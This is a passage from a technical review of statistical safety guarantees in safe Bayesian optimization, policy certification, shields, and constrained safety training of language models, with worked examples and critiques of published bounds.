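If the model predicts a distance of 12 cm at some speed, with a standard deviation of 4 cm, a width factor of 2 gives a lower limit of 4 cm, and SafeOpt may try that speed. A width factor of 4 gives a lower limit of −4 cm, so SafeOpt may not try it. The original algorithm also uses a bound on the slope of g to extend the limit from one setting to its neighbours, but a variant popular in robotics omits that bound.

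SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting if g stays inside the confidence interval at every setting after every trial. The theory gives a width factor for which this holds with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε covers the whole run. There is no separate β because the noise that could make the model wrong comes from the same run.

### What the width factor depends on

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a formula that a computer can evaluate after every trial:

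width factor = B + (R/s) √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/ε) ).

One printed version counts the determinant term twice, which only makes the interval wider. K is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far, and s is the standard deviation of the noise assumed in the model. Both are known. The real noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. An engineer can learn something about R by repeating a trial at a safe setting.

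B is an upper bound on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm of g, which measures how large and how wiggly g is relative to the kernel. If the kernel has a maximum of 1, a bump with the kernel's shape and a height of 1 has norm 1. The sum of a hundred such bumps, far enough apart not to overlap, has norm 10.

The norm is in the formula because it limits how far a function can depart from the model's prediction. Without noise, the error at any setting is at most B times σ(x). Before the first trial, the model predicts zero everywhere with a standard deviation of 1, and a function with norm 10 can reach a value of 10. So a width factor of 2 would be too small for some functions with that norm, even without noise.

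Trials cannot provide an upper bound on the norm without further assumptions. The model can compute the smallest norm of any function that passes through a set of exact readings, but this is only a lower bound, because the true function may have another bump where no trial has reached. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the norm from how this lower bound grows as the readings become denser. The method assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It also needs noise-free readings and safe access to the function, which an engineer using SafeOpt does not have. Newer work on safe learning often still takes the bound as given, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for each component of a system's unknown dynamics.

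### Fixing the factor at 2

Published implementations avoid the problem by using a constant. Fiedler and colleagues list papers that set the width factor to 2, 3 or 4. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) knew of no application in which anyone had determined a bound on the norm. Older formulas gave engineers another reason to use a constant. They contained large numerical factors or a quantity that is difficult to compute, and the resulting intervals could be so wide that SafeOpt never left its starting point.

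SafeOpt's guarantee has to hold at all settings at once, for one fixed function. A normal variable stays within two standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, but that figure doesn't justify a factor of 2 here, because it applies to a single setting and assumes the function is drawn at random from the model.

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals in isolation. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and, for each one, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. They gave the model the correct kernel and set the width factor to 2. On average, the function left the interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points. The test was demanding because the readings came from only a quarter of the range over which they checked the intervals.

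They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, each time from a random safe start. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that some settings were safe and others unsafe, and gave the algorithm a valid bound on the slope. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with the width factor fixed at 2, and in no runs with the derived factor, the true norm and ε = 1%.

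The 2,862 failures come from the worst of 100 functions in a larger comparison. The table gives the results for all 100, again with 10,000 runs per function. Performance is the function's value at the setting SafeOpt ranked best at the end, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Width factor | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
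|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Derived, norm understated as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Derived, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Derived, norm overstated as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |

An engineer whose machine resembled a typical function from this set would face a risk of about 4% with the fixed factor, not 29%. But SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for every function that meets its assumptions, and the engineer can't tell beforehand whether her machine resembles one of the riskier functions.

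### A correct formula with a wrong input

The second row of the table shows a different failure, in which the team used the proper formula but entered a norm of 2.5 when the true value was 10. On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial, although the formula's bound was 1%. The average over all functions was 0.86%, so someone who checked only the average would have concluded that the guarantee held.

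Replacing the constant with the formula therefore restores the guarantee only if the engineer can justify the value of B. Otherwise she is guessing the norm instead of the width factor. The norm may be harder to judge, because engineers have no experience of what a norm of 2.5 or 10 means for a motor or a robot.

Choosing a very large norm to be safe can also prevent SafeOpt from starting to explore. This happened in 30% of runs with the true norm and in 68% with double that value. With the true norm, none of a million runs was unsafe, although the tolerance allowed 10,000, so the derived factor was far more cautious than these functions required.

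The engineer also has to choose the right kernel, and a function's norm depends on that choice. When Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale four times too long, the worst function had unsafe trials in 943 of 10,000 runs. (They also report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, which is inconsistent with a rate of 9.43% for the worst function.) Many implementations adjust the length scale to the data during the search, and Menn and colleagues cite two applications in which this led to safety violations.

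### Safety from a bound on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm that needs neither the norm nor a correct kernel for safety. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO) relies on two assumptions. The safety function changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings, and no reading is wrong by more than E. After a reading y at setting x, the algorithm adds every setting x′ for which

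y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof takes two steps. The error is at most E, so the true value at x is at least y − E. Between x and x′, the function can fall by at most L times the distance, so its value at x′ is at least the left side of the inequality, which is at least h. If the search starts with a safe setting, every later setting is safe.

This guarantee involves no probability. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but a poor model can only slow the search, so the engineer can tune the width factor freely.

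Suppose the robot's test drive gives a reading of 12 cm, E is 1 cm, and each extra metre per second reduces the distance by at most 20 cm. The engineer may then raise the speed by up to 0.55 metres per second. If the true slope can reach 30 cm, the same step could take the robot 5.5 cm into the zone. The guarantee again depends on an input that trials alone cannot confirm, but a slope has a physical meaning. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving the slope bound from physical knowledge or detailed simulations in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, and leave practitioners to judge the assumption case by case.

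The noise assumption is also strict, since no finite E bounds normally distributed noise. If the engineer sets E to three standard deviations, there is a 2.7% chance that at least one of 20 readings will be too high by more than E. If one is, the proof does not apply to that run, though the robot may still be safe.

LoSBO also gives up SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach. In the experiments it still reached a performance of 90.9%, higher than any version of SafeOpt in the table. None of its runs were unsafe, and only 0.02% failed to start. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which an engineer cannot do in practice. Their tests with wrong inputs varied the kernel and its length scale, which LoSBO's safety does not depend on.

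#### A test on a real car

Menn and colleagues extended the method to several limits and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a test track, at speeds up to about 55 km/h. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and avoid turning too sharply after a simulated disturbance. They estimated the slope bounds from simulations and expert knowledge.

The first experiment tuned one parameter in 15 trials and improved the performance measure by 70%. The second tuned three parameters in 13 trials and improved it by a further 28%. No trial broke a limit, but even if all 28 trials were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that the violation probability per trial was below about 10%.

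A communication fault also fed false readings to the algorithm during the tests. Menn and colleagues take the result as a sign of robustness, but the proof covers false readings only if their errors stay within E. In simulation, a version of SafeOpt with several limits had no violations either, so these experiments do not show that LoSBO is safer in practice.

### Sampling the noise

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) keeps the norm and replaces the noise part of the width factor. Real noise can have heavy tails or depend on the setting, and the usual formula covers neither case in general. The method draws simulated noise values at each trial, takes the largest as a bound and uses the scenario theorem to limit how often the real noise exceeds it. The engineer needs a noise model to sample from.

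Their experiments use ε = 10% and β = 0.1%. For a single safety function, this takes 71 noise samples at the first trial and 171 at the 200th, because the method divides β among all the trials. The proof does not divide ε this way. Each trial's noise bound may fail with probability up to 10%, and the width factor combines the bounds from all trials so far, yet the safety theorem states a 10% risk for the entire run. By Boole's inequality, the proven bound on the total risk reaches 100% after ten trials and so guarantees nothing. The real risk is probably much lower, since a new noise value exceeds the largest of 71 samples only about 1.4% of the time. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) states its safety theorem per iteration, so its risk also adds up over a run.

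In one example, Tokmak and colleagues show that the standard method tries an unsafe setting when the noise has heavy tails and grows with the setting. But they gave the standard method an R of 0.00001, while the noise at a setting of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.11. An R that far below the noise level could make the standard formula fail even with normally distributed noise.

The norm remains the weak point. Tokmak and colleagues criticize fixed width factors, but their own theorem assumes that the norm is known, and they set it to 1 in every experiment. This value is correct by construction for the synthetic functions, but they give no reason for using it on the simulated robot arm, which completed 200 trials without a violation.

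### The record on real machines

Many successful applications have used fixed width factors. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of safe Bayesian optimization on drones, rotating drives, a pendulum and a walking robot. It reports that most practical applications set the width factor to a constant such as 2 or 3, and argues that this often invalidates the guarantee but can still produce useful "cautious" behaviour.

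Many of these applications use a short length scale, which may explain part of this success. A short length scale makes the model uncertain even close to past trials, so the search moves in small steps, which can make up for a width factor that is too small. Some machines may also have safety functions with a low norm, for which a factor of 2 or 3 is large enough.

Safe Bayesian optimization has sometimes violated its safety limits, however. Stenger and colleagues mention safety violations on an autonomous race car, which its developers attributed to wrong model settings. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tuned six parameters of an electric motor with three methods that monitored the same three limits. Over five runs of 100 trials each, the methods had 39, 61 and 39 violations. The same methods had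 no violations on synthetic test functions.

Most of these violations were slow or inaccurate responses, and Wang and colleagues saw no damage to the motor. They treat only the limit on the control signal's energy as a hard safety constraint. This distinction makes sense for a motor on a test bench, where a bad trial does little harm, but one unstable setting can make a drone crash.

Past successes also provide little evidence about a new machine, because a width factor that worked on one drone carries over to another machine only if the two safety functions are similar relative to their kernels. An engineer who tunes the width factor by trial and error may try unsafe settings, and the safety problem SafeOpt was designed for allows no such tuning phase.

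Using the derived factor isn't always practical either, since the search may never begin. If failed trials have minor consequences, a fixed factor is a reasonable way to search cautiously, provided nobody reports the theorem's ε as the risk. Where a failure would be serious, Wang and colleagues recommend adding physical interlocks, emergency shutdown conditions or a separate safety filter.

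## Restoring a guarantee after training: held-out tests and shields

An engineer can certify a finished policy by freezing it, running it on fresh, independent trials and counting the failures. The guarantee depends only on these trials, so it is equally valid whether the policy was trained with a vacuous bound, a tuned constant or no theory.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a policy's violation probability is above ε. Each trial then succeeds with probability below 1 − ε, and N trials all succeed with probability below (1 − ε)^N. An engineer who accepts the policy only after N clean trials therefore makes a mistake with probability at most β if

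N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

With β = 5%, a 1% tolerance takes 299 clean trials, and a tolerance of one in a million takes about 3 million. The formula matches the scenario bound for a single decision variable, but here the number of weights in the policy doesn't affect the number of trials needed, because the weights were chosen without using the trials.

A trial can be a whole run. If the robot completes 299 runs of 100 steps without entering the forbidden zone, the 1% bound covers the whole run, so ε doesn't have to be divided among the steps. But small tolerances require many trials. Three million ten-second drone flights, for example, would take almost a year of continuous flying.

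Most robotics studies run far fewer trials, about 20 to 40 according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Thirty trials without a violation show with 95% confidence only that the violation probability is below 9.5%.

### When some trials fail

A policy needs to be much safer than the tolerance to pass a zero-failure test reliably. If its violation probability is 0.5%, half the tolerance, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation. Allowing some failures makes a policy that meets the tolerance more likely to pass, but the test then requires more trials.

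If k of N trials fail, the exact upper bound on the violation probability is the largest e for which

Σ C(N, i) eⁱ (1 − e)^(N−i) ≥ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures when the violation probability is e. The bound therefore rules out every value of e that would make so few failures too unlikely. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, call this the holdout method. For ε = 1% and β = 5%, it gives these tests:

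| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the violation probability is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

The engineer has to choose a row before testing. If she plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 trials, her chance of accepting a policy whose failure rate is at the 1% limit rises from 5% to 7.6%.

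### Testing more than one policy

Suppose the engineer trains 100 policies, tests them all on the same 299 trials and keeps one that never fails. If every policy is just over the limit and their failures are independent, at least one passes with probability 99.4%. The engineer can correct for this by again applying Boole's inequality and using β/100 for each policy, which raises the number of trials from 299 to 757. Even a million candidates would need only 1,673 trials, provided the engineer fixed the list before looking at the test results.

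Retraining after a failed test breaks that condition. If she studies the failed trials and retrains the policy to handle them, they become training data, and a clean result on the same trials no longer supports the bound.

Reusing the trials does less harm if she learns only that the policy failed. Her second policy is then what her procedure produces after one failure, her third is what it produces after two, and so on. The test data determine how far down this list she goes, but not what is on it. She therefore still needs 757 trials to allow up to 100 attempts on them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) extends this argument to more general cases. Its "reusable holdout" lets an analyst query the test data only through an algorithm whose answers together form a short record. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method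 can handle grows only with the square of the size of the test set.

Even with fresh trials for every attempt, repeated testing can eventually pass a policy that exceeds the limit. If training keeps producing policies just over the limit and each one faces a new test at β = 5%, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds half by the 14th attempt. The engineer can instead use β/2 for the first test, β/4 for the second and so on, which keeps the total chance of passing such a policy below β however often she tries. The first test then needs 368 clean trials, the second 437, and each further test about 69 more than the last.

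Published guarantees can contain the same mistake. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) questions an earlier result that uses the full β at each of several stages of inference, because the chance of an error in at least one stage could exceed β.

### Simulators and changed conditions

Simulation makes 3 million trials practical, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated robot. Badithela and colleagues correct for the difference between simulation and hardware by running some trials in both. Their estimate of real performance is the average over all simulations plus the average difference between the real and simulated results in the paired trials. The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is biased. In their experiments with robot arms, the method needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials to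 reach a similar interval. When the simulator was too inaccurate, the method gave no benefit over hardware trials alone.

The simulator no longer saves real trials when the goal is to certify that failures are rare. Suppose it predicts no failures and agrees with the hardware in every paired trial. The robot might still fail in 1% of runs for a reason the simulator leaves out, such as a worn bearing. Ruling that out with 95% confidence takes 299 real trials, the same number as without a simulator. An engineer can use fewer only if she has some other reason to trust the simulator.

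Real trials raise a similar problem if conditions change after deployment. Suppose the robot passes its test on dry floors, but 5% of its later runs are on wet ones. The 1% bound covers only the dry runs, so the overall violation probability can be as high as 5.95%. Software updates and continued learning also end the guarantee, because it covers only the policy the engineer froze.

### The Seldonian procedure

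A training algorithm can include the test and refuse to return a policy that fails it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, that should be at most zero, and chooses β. The algorithm must return a solution with g above zero with probability at most β. It works as follows:

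1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the coming test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate.
4. If the bound is at most zero, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The last option is necessary because there may be too little data to certify anything. An earlier paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), suggests falling back on the existing system when this happens. It points out that an algorithm that never returns a solution is trivially Seldonian, so designers should also compare how often their algorithms find one.

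The choice of confidence bound in step 3 matters a great deal. Thomas and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any bounded quantity, and Student's t-test, which assumes that averages are approximately normal. They call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. For rare failures, the approximation can be very poor. After 100 clean trials, the sample variance is zero, so a t-test gives an upper bound of 0% on the violation probability, while the exact bound is 3.0%. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but it needs 14,979 clean trials to prove a 1% bound, compared with 299 for the exact formula.

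Thomas and colleagues tested the method on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. They required that a new dosing policy not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. A standard algorithm that only penalized low blood sugar often returned policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 repetitions, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues present this as a proof of principle and do not recommend the policies for patients. The constraint only compares a new policy with the existing one, so if the existing treatment is dangerous, an equally dangerous one satisfies it.

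β is easy to misread here. It limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe solution, counting the times it returns none. Among the solutions it does return, the unsafe share can be much larger. Suppose 90% of candidates are just over the 1% limit and the other 10% have a violation probability of 0.1%. In a test of 299 clean trials, 5% of the unsafe candidates pass and 74% of the safe ones. About 38% of the accepted policies are then unsafe, although the test works exactly as designed. Good training is therefore still important even with a valid final test.

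Researchers have since applied the procedure to language models.

### Bellman distributional certificates

A held-out test certifies one policy at a time. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses the same data to certify every policy in a large class. The method works for systems with a finite number of states and actions, and it certifies that the discounted total cost of a run exceeds a budget with probability at most ε.

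For each combination of state, remaining budget and time, the method tabulates the probability that the budget will run out under a given policy. It fills in the table backwards from the end of the run, since the risk now is the average of the risks in the possible next states. It rounds costs up and the starting budget down, so rounding can only overstate the risk.

The transition probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm samples the next state many times for every state and action. It builds a confidence set around each estimated distribution and uses the worst distribution in the set at every step. If all the sets contain the true distributions, which happens with probability at least 1 − β, the table overstates the risk of every policy at once. The algorithm can therefore search for the best certified policy without dividing β among the candidates. If it finds none that meets a slightly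 tightened limit, it returns "unresolved".

This coverage takes a lot of data. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations of state and action, each with at most two possible next states, and 1,500 samples for one combination all lead to a safe state. With β = 5%, the confidence set still allows a 1.1% chance of moving to a bad state instead. If one such move breaks the limit and the same uncertainty applies at all 100 steps of a run, the certified risk is 68%. Lowering that risk to 1% would take about 220,000 samples for each combination, whereas testing one finished policy takes 299 runs.

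In Lu and Yi's main experiment, a battery in a 14-node power grid had to keep the probability of excessive line overloads at or below 15%. They ran their algorithm 60 times at each sample size. With 1,500 samples per state and action, it returned a policy in 59 runs, and with 5,000 it found the best deterministic policy every time. A method that limited expected cost instead of this probability returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With exact knowledge of the grid, that method's best policy earned only about 0.2% less, so the main benefit of Lu and Yi's algorithm in this example was that it needed less data.

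The theory assumes a known limit on the number of possible next states and a planner that can solve the remaining optimization problem, which may be very hard. The algorithm must also sample from any state on demand, which usually requires a simulator.

For policies that choose actions at random, Lu and Yi give a second algorithm that avoids the table. It trains a candidate with policy gradients and tests it on fresh runs, again returning "unresolved" if the candidate fails. The test is valid but inefficient at small tolerances. With ε = 1%, β = 5% and a safety margin of one percentage point, the test uses 73,778 runs and accepts the policy if at most 0.5% of them fail. The exact binomial bound could justify the same rule with about 1,200 runs.

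### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to set a threshold from data. It uses a score that is higher for worse outcomes and calculates it for K calibration outcomes that were not used to design it. The threshold is the calibration score with rank (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest. A new outcome's score is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most ε.

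For the robot, the score is the position error and the threshold is the margin. With 1,000 recorded errors and ε = 1%, the margin is the tenth-largest error. The guarantee is an average over possible logs as well as future runs, and for 46% of logs the true violation probability is above 1%. To keep this percentage (β) at or below 5%, an engineer must use the fifth-largest error, which gives a β of 2.9%.

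This is the same calculation as in the scenario approach with discarded samples. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, write the threshold as the solution to a problem with one decision variable: discard the largest scores and find the smallest number that is at least as large as all the rest. The scenario theorem then gives both the average guarantee and the one with a β. Conversely, they use conformal prediction to derive the known scenario bound on the average violation probability for convex problems that always have as many support scenarios as variables.

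Confusing the two kinds of guarantee can have a large effect. Dietrich and colleagues used conformal prediction and the scenario method to adjust a region meant to contain an oscillator's future states, with 1,047 samples and a tolerance of 5%. Conformal prediction, with its usual average guarantee, left out 51 samples, while the scenario method, with β set to one in a billion, left out six.

Dietrich and colleagues also prove that the methods produce identical regions when their parameters match, but their formula for matching the parameters doesn't work in practice. With 1,000 samples and β = 5%, it gives a tolerance of about 0.017%, and conformal prediction would need about 6,000 samples to set any finite threshold at that level. O'Sullivan and colleagues' argument avoids this problem.

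Both papers criticize earlier work for choosing the error rate after counting the violations, because the theorem requires the engineer to fix the rate in advance. Dietrich and colleagues correct this by dividing β among all possible counts. With 1,500 samples, their correction gives an average bound of 2.8%, compared with 2.3% for the holdout method, which accounts for the count from the start.

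### Sampled barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. If every transition from a safe state keeps h at or above some fixed positive fraction of its previous value, the system can never leave the safe set. Proving this for every transition requires a model of the system. Wu, Wagner and colleagues instead check the condition on sampled transitions and use the scenario theorem to bound the probability that a new transition violates it.

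The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − β, at least a stated share of the states in the safe set have at least a stated probability of a safe next step. If the scenario theorem shows that a random transition from a random state fails with probability at most 0.1%, then by Markov's inequality at most 10% of the states can have a failure probability above 1%. Establishing that 0.1% bound with the simple scenario rule takes about 26,000 transitions when h has ten adjustable parameters and β = 5%.

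Wu and colleagues propose applying the certificate again at every step, but acknowledge that it does not guarantee that every trajectory is safe. They consider stronger guarantees over many steps generally infeasible without more knowledge of the system. Like the uniformly sampled safe sets described earlier, the certificate does not bound the risk over a whole run, because the robot may spend most of its time in states the certificate does not cover. Testing complete runs does bound this risk, but only on average over the starting states used in the test.

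In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) build barrier certificates from whole runs of a trained policy. They compute a strict and a lenient certificate, then retrain the policy from starting points likely to lead to states where the two differ. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, this narrowed their bounds on the violation probability from 21–48% to 10–15%, with 1,000 runs and β = 0.1%. On a simulated four-legged robot, the upper bound fell from 41% to 18%.

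These bounds are loose for the amount of data. A plain held-out test of 1,000 runs would give a 15% upper bound even if about 115 of them had failed. Unlike a failure count, the certificates show where the policy is likely to be safe. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the sampled runs are representative of deployment. As the wet-floor example shows, this can be the weakest part of the guarantee, though Prashant and Easwaran call the assumption trivial.

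### Shields that act during operation

A shield checks each action a policy is about to take and replaces those that look too dangerous. Early shields used a model of the environment to block unsafe actions. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield that learns from experience and adjusts the probability of each action instead of blocking actions outright.

ProSh adds to the state a risk budget, the expected cost the robot may still incur. A learned backup critic estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action, and a backup policy chooses the action with the lowest estimate. The main policy proposes actions and assigns each a budget no smaller than the critic's estimate. If the average proposed budget exceeds the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the backup action until it no longer does.

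Suppose the remaining budget is 0.5, the proposed action needs a budget of 2, and the backup action needs 0.1. The shield allows the proposed action with probability 21% and takes the backup action otherwise, so the average budget needed is 0.5. The robot then continues with a budget of 2 or 0.1, depending on which action it took. If the budget falls below the lowest estimate, the shield allows only the backup action.

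If the starting budget is at least the critic's lowest estimate, the theorem limits the expected discounted cost to

starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99, the error counts 200 times. An error of 0.05 would raise a limit of 10 to 20. Like the worst-case term in constrained policy optimization, Δ includes states the robot has never visited, so test data alone cannot bound it. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues cite conditions under which the error shrinks to zero with enough training, but early in training it may be large. They prove that the shield need not sacrifice reward only for deterministic environments, and only as the critic's error vanishes.

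The guarantee also covers expected cost, despite the word "probabilistic" in the paper's title. The experiments' limits of 5 or 10 per episode do not usefully bound the probability of a violation.

The full version of *ProSh* (2025) reports tests on six simulated tasks, with three training runs each. The cost stayed below the limit throughout training in two tasks that limited a robot's speed, but only after the first few steps in two tasks that required circling inside a boundary. In the two tasks where robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the average cost was below the limit, but in at least one of them the variation between runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, an existing method that also tracks a remaining budget, was safe in all six tasks. It earned the highest reward in one of the speed tasks but very little in the goal tasks.

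The printed implementation also differs from the theory at one point. The theory raises any proposed budget below the critic's estimate to that estimate. The printed version takes the smaller of the two numbers, which would let the policy take a risky action by proposing too small a budget for it. This may be a misprint, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should use the larger number.

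An engineer who needs a bound on failures can freeze the policy, the critic and the shield and test them together. If 299 runs produce no failures, she gets the 1% bound at β = 5% without knowing how accurate the critic is.

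## Safety constraints in language model training

Whether a language model's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, so harm can't be counted as directly as a robot's entries into a forbidden zone on a map. Researchers usually train a second model to score harm and then constrain the score. Most of the earlier methods then apply, with the language model as the policy and the user's prompt as the starting state. Each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the answer.

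### Limiting the average harm score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to give answers with high reward while staying close to its starting point. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, for example when a user asks for help with a crime. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, the published version of a 2023 preprint, therefore treat the two separately. They train a reward model on helpfulness and a cost model on harmlessness. The cost model C gives each prompt x and answer y a score, which should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model maximizes its average reward subject to

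E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

where the average covers both the prompts and the model's own answers. *Safe RLHF* enforces this with PPO and a Lagrangian, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes. This is one of the methods that Ray and colleagues tested on Safety Gym.

Negative scores make this a weak constraint. Suppose 95% of answers score −2 and 5% score +30. The average is −0.4, so the constraint holds even though one answer in 20 is severely harmful. If harmless answers average −a and harmful ones +h, the harmful share can be as large as a/(a + h). When a and h are equal, half of the answers can be harmful. Liu, Wu and colleagues make the same objection in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), that very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If scores could not be negative, an average of at most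 d would limit the share of answers scoring c or more to d/c, but no such limit exists when negative scores are allowed.

The training method also lacks a convergence proof that applies to language models. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say earlier approaches were validated only empirically, and prove that two new algorithms converge. These algorithms still constrain an average, and the proof assumes a separate parameter for each state-action pair. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, so no language model can meet this assumption.

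### Comparing whole distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show that limiting the average cost of a model's answers can leave some of them harmful. They used Safe RLHF to train a model with 3 billion weights under a stricter average limit of −10, and about 7% of its answers still counted as harmful under the same cost model.

Their alternative, RAD, starts from a much stronger requirement called first-order stochastic dominance. Every quantile of the new model's costs must be no higher than the same quantile for a reference model. If this requirement is met, the share of answers above any level of harm cannot exceed the reference model's share.

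The constraint that RAD trains with is different. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of answers stays at or below, it requires

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ 10.

The constraint integrates the improvements across quantiles and ignores the quantiles that got worse. Suppose the best 90% of answers improve by 12 points each and the worst 10% get worse by 50. The integral is 10.8, so the constraint holds. But the average cost has fallen by only 5.8 points, so the model would have failed a constraint requiring a 10-point fall in the average.

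In general, the fall in the average equals the improvements minus the deteriorations. Any model whose average falls by 10 therefore also satisfies the RAD constraint, so the basic version of RAD is an outer relaxation of the constraint it was meant to strengthen. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not certify dominance by itself, because their guarantee requires the deteriorations to vanish. They say this typically happens near the end of training.

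RAD can also give more weight to the worst quantiles. In the experiments, 97% of answers counted as safe with weights based on CVaR, compared with 92% without weighting, 88% for a version focused on a single quantile, and 93% for Safe RLHF. The paper describes all the RAD variants as safer than Safe RLHF, but its table shows that the unweighted and single-quantile versions scored lower.

Liu and colleagues also use CVaR, but as an objective. Their model maximizes the average reward over the worst share of answers to each prompt, and users can choose the size of that share without retraining. The method sets no limit, so it does not bound the probability of a harmful answer.

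### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to adapt it to a new task, and it can make the model less safe even when the new data are harmless. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) places a chance constraint on this loss of safety.

The method starts with a reference model and a list of prompts, each paired with a safe answer. For pair i, let Δᵢ be the increase in the negative log-probability of the safe answer since fine-tuning began. An increase of 0.1 means that the model has become about 10% less likely to give exactly that answer. The constraint allows Δᵢ to exceed a threshold τ for at most a share ε of the pairs.

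To make this differentiable, they replace the count with the ramp from the section on convex substitutes, with a fixed slope s:

average of max(0, 1 + s(Δᵢ − τ)) ≤ ε.

Their main experiments use τ = 0.1, s = 10 and ε = 5%. With these values, 1 + 10(Δᵢ − 0.1) is simply 10Δᵢ, and the constraint becomes

average of max(0, Δᵢ) ≤ 0.005.

The method thus limits an average, although it was designed to go beyond average safety. This limit still ensures that at most 5% of the pairs on the list have an increase above 0.1, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Taking the maximum of each change and zero is essential because it stops improvements on some pairs from offsetting losses on others.

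The constraint is often much stricter than a 5% limit on failures. With 5,000 pairs, the increases can total at most 25. That allows nearly 250 failures if each pair barely exceeds the threshold, but only 25 if each increases by 1.

#### Correcting the gradient

Let g be the left side of the ramp constraint minus ε, so that g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and let L be the loss on the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction −∇L. Entesari and Fazlyab choose the closest direction v that satisfies

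∇g·v ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive setting. If −∇L already satisfies this, the step stays the same. Otherwise the solution is

v = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = (κg − ∇g·∇L) / |∇g|².

The program computes λ from scratch at every step, as constrained policy optimization does, so it avoids the delays of a Lagrangian method. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

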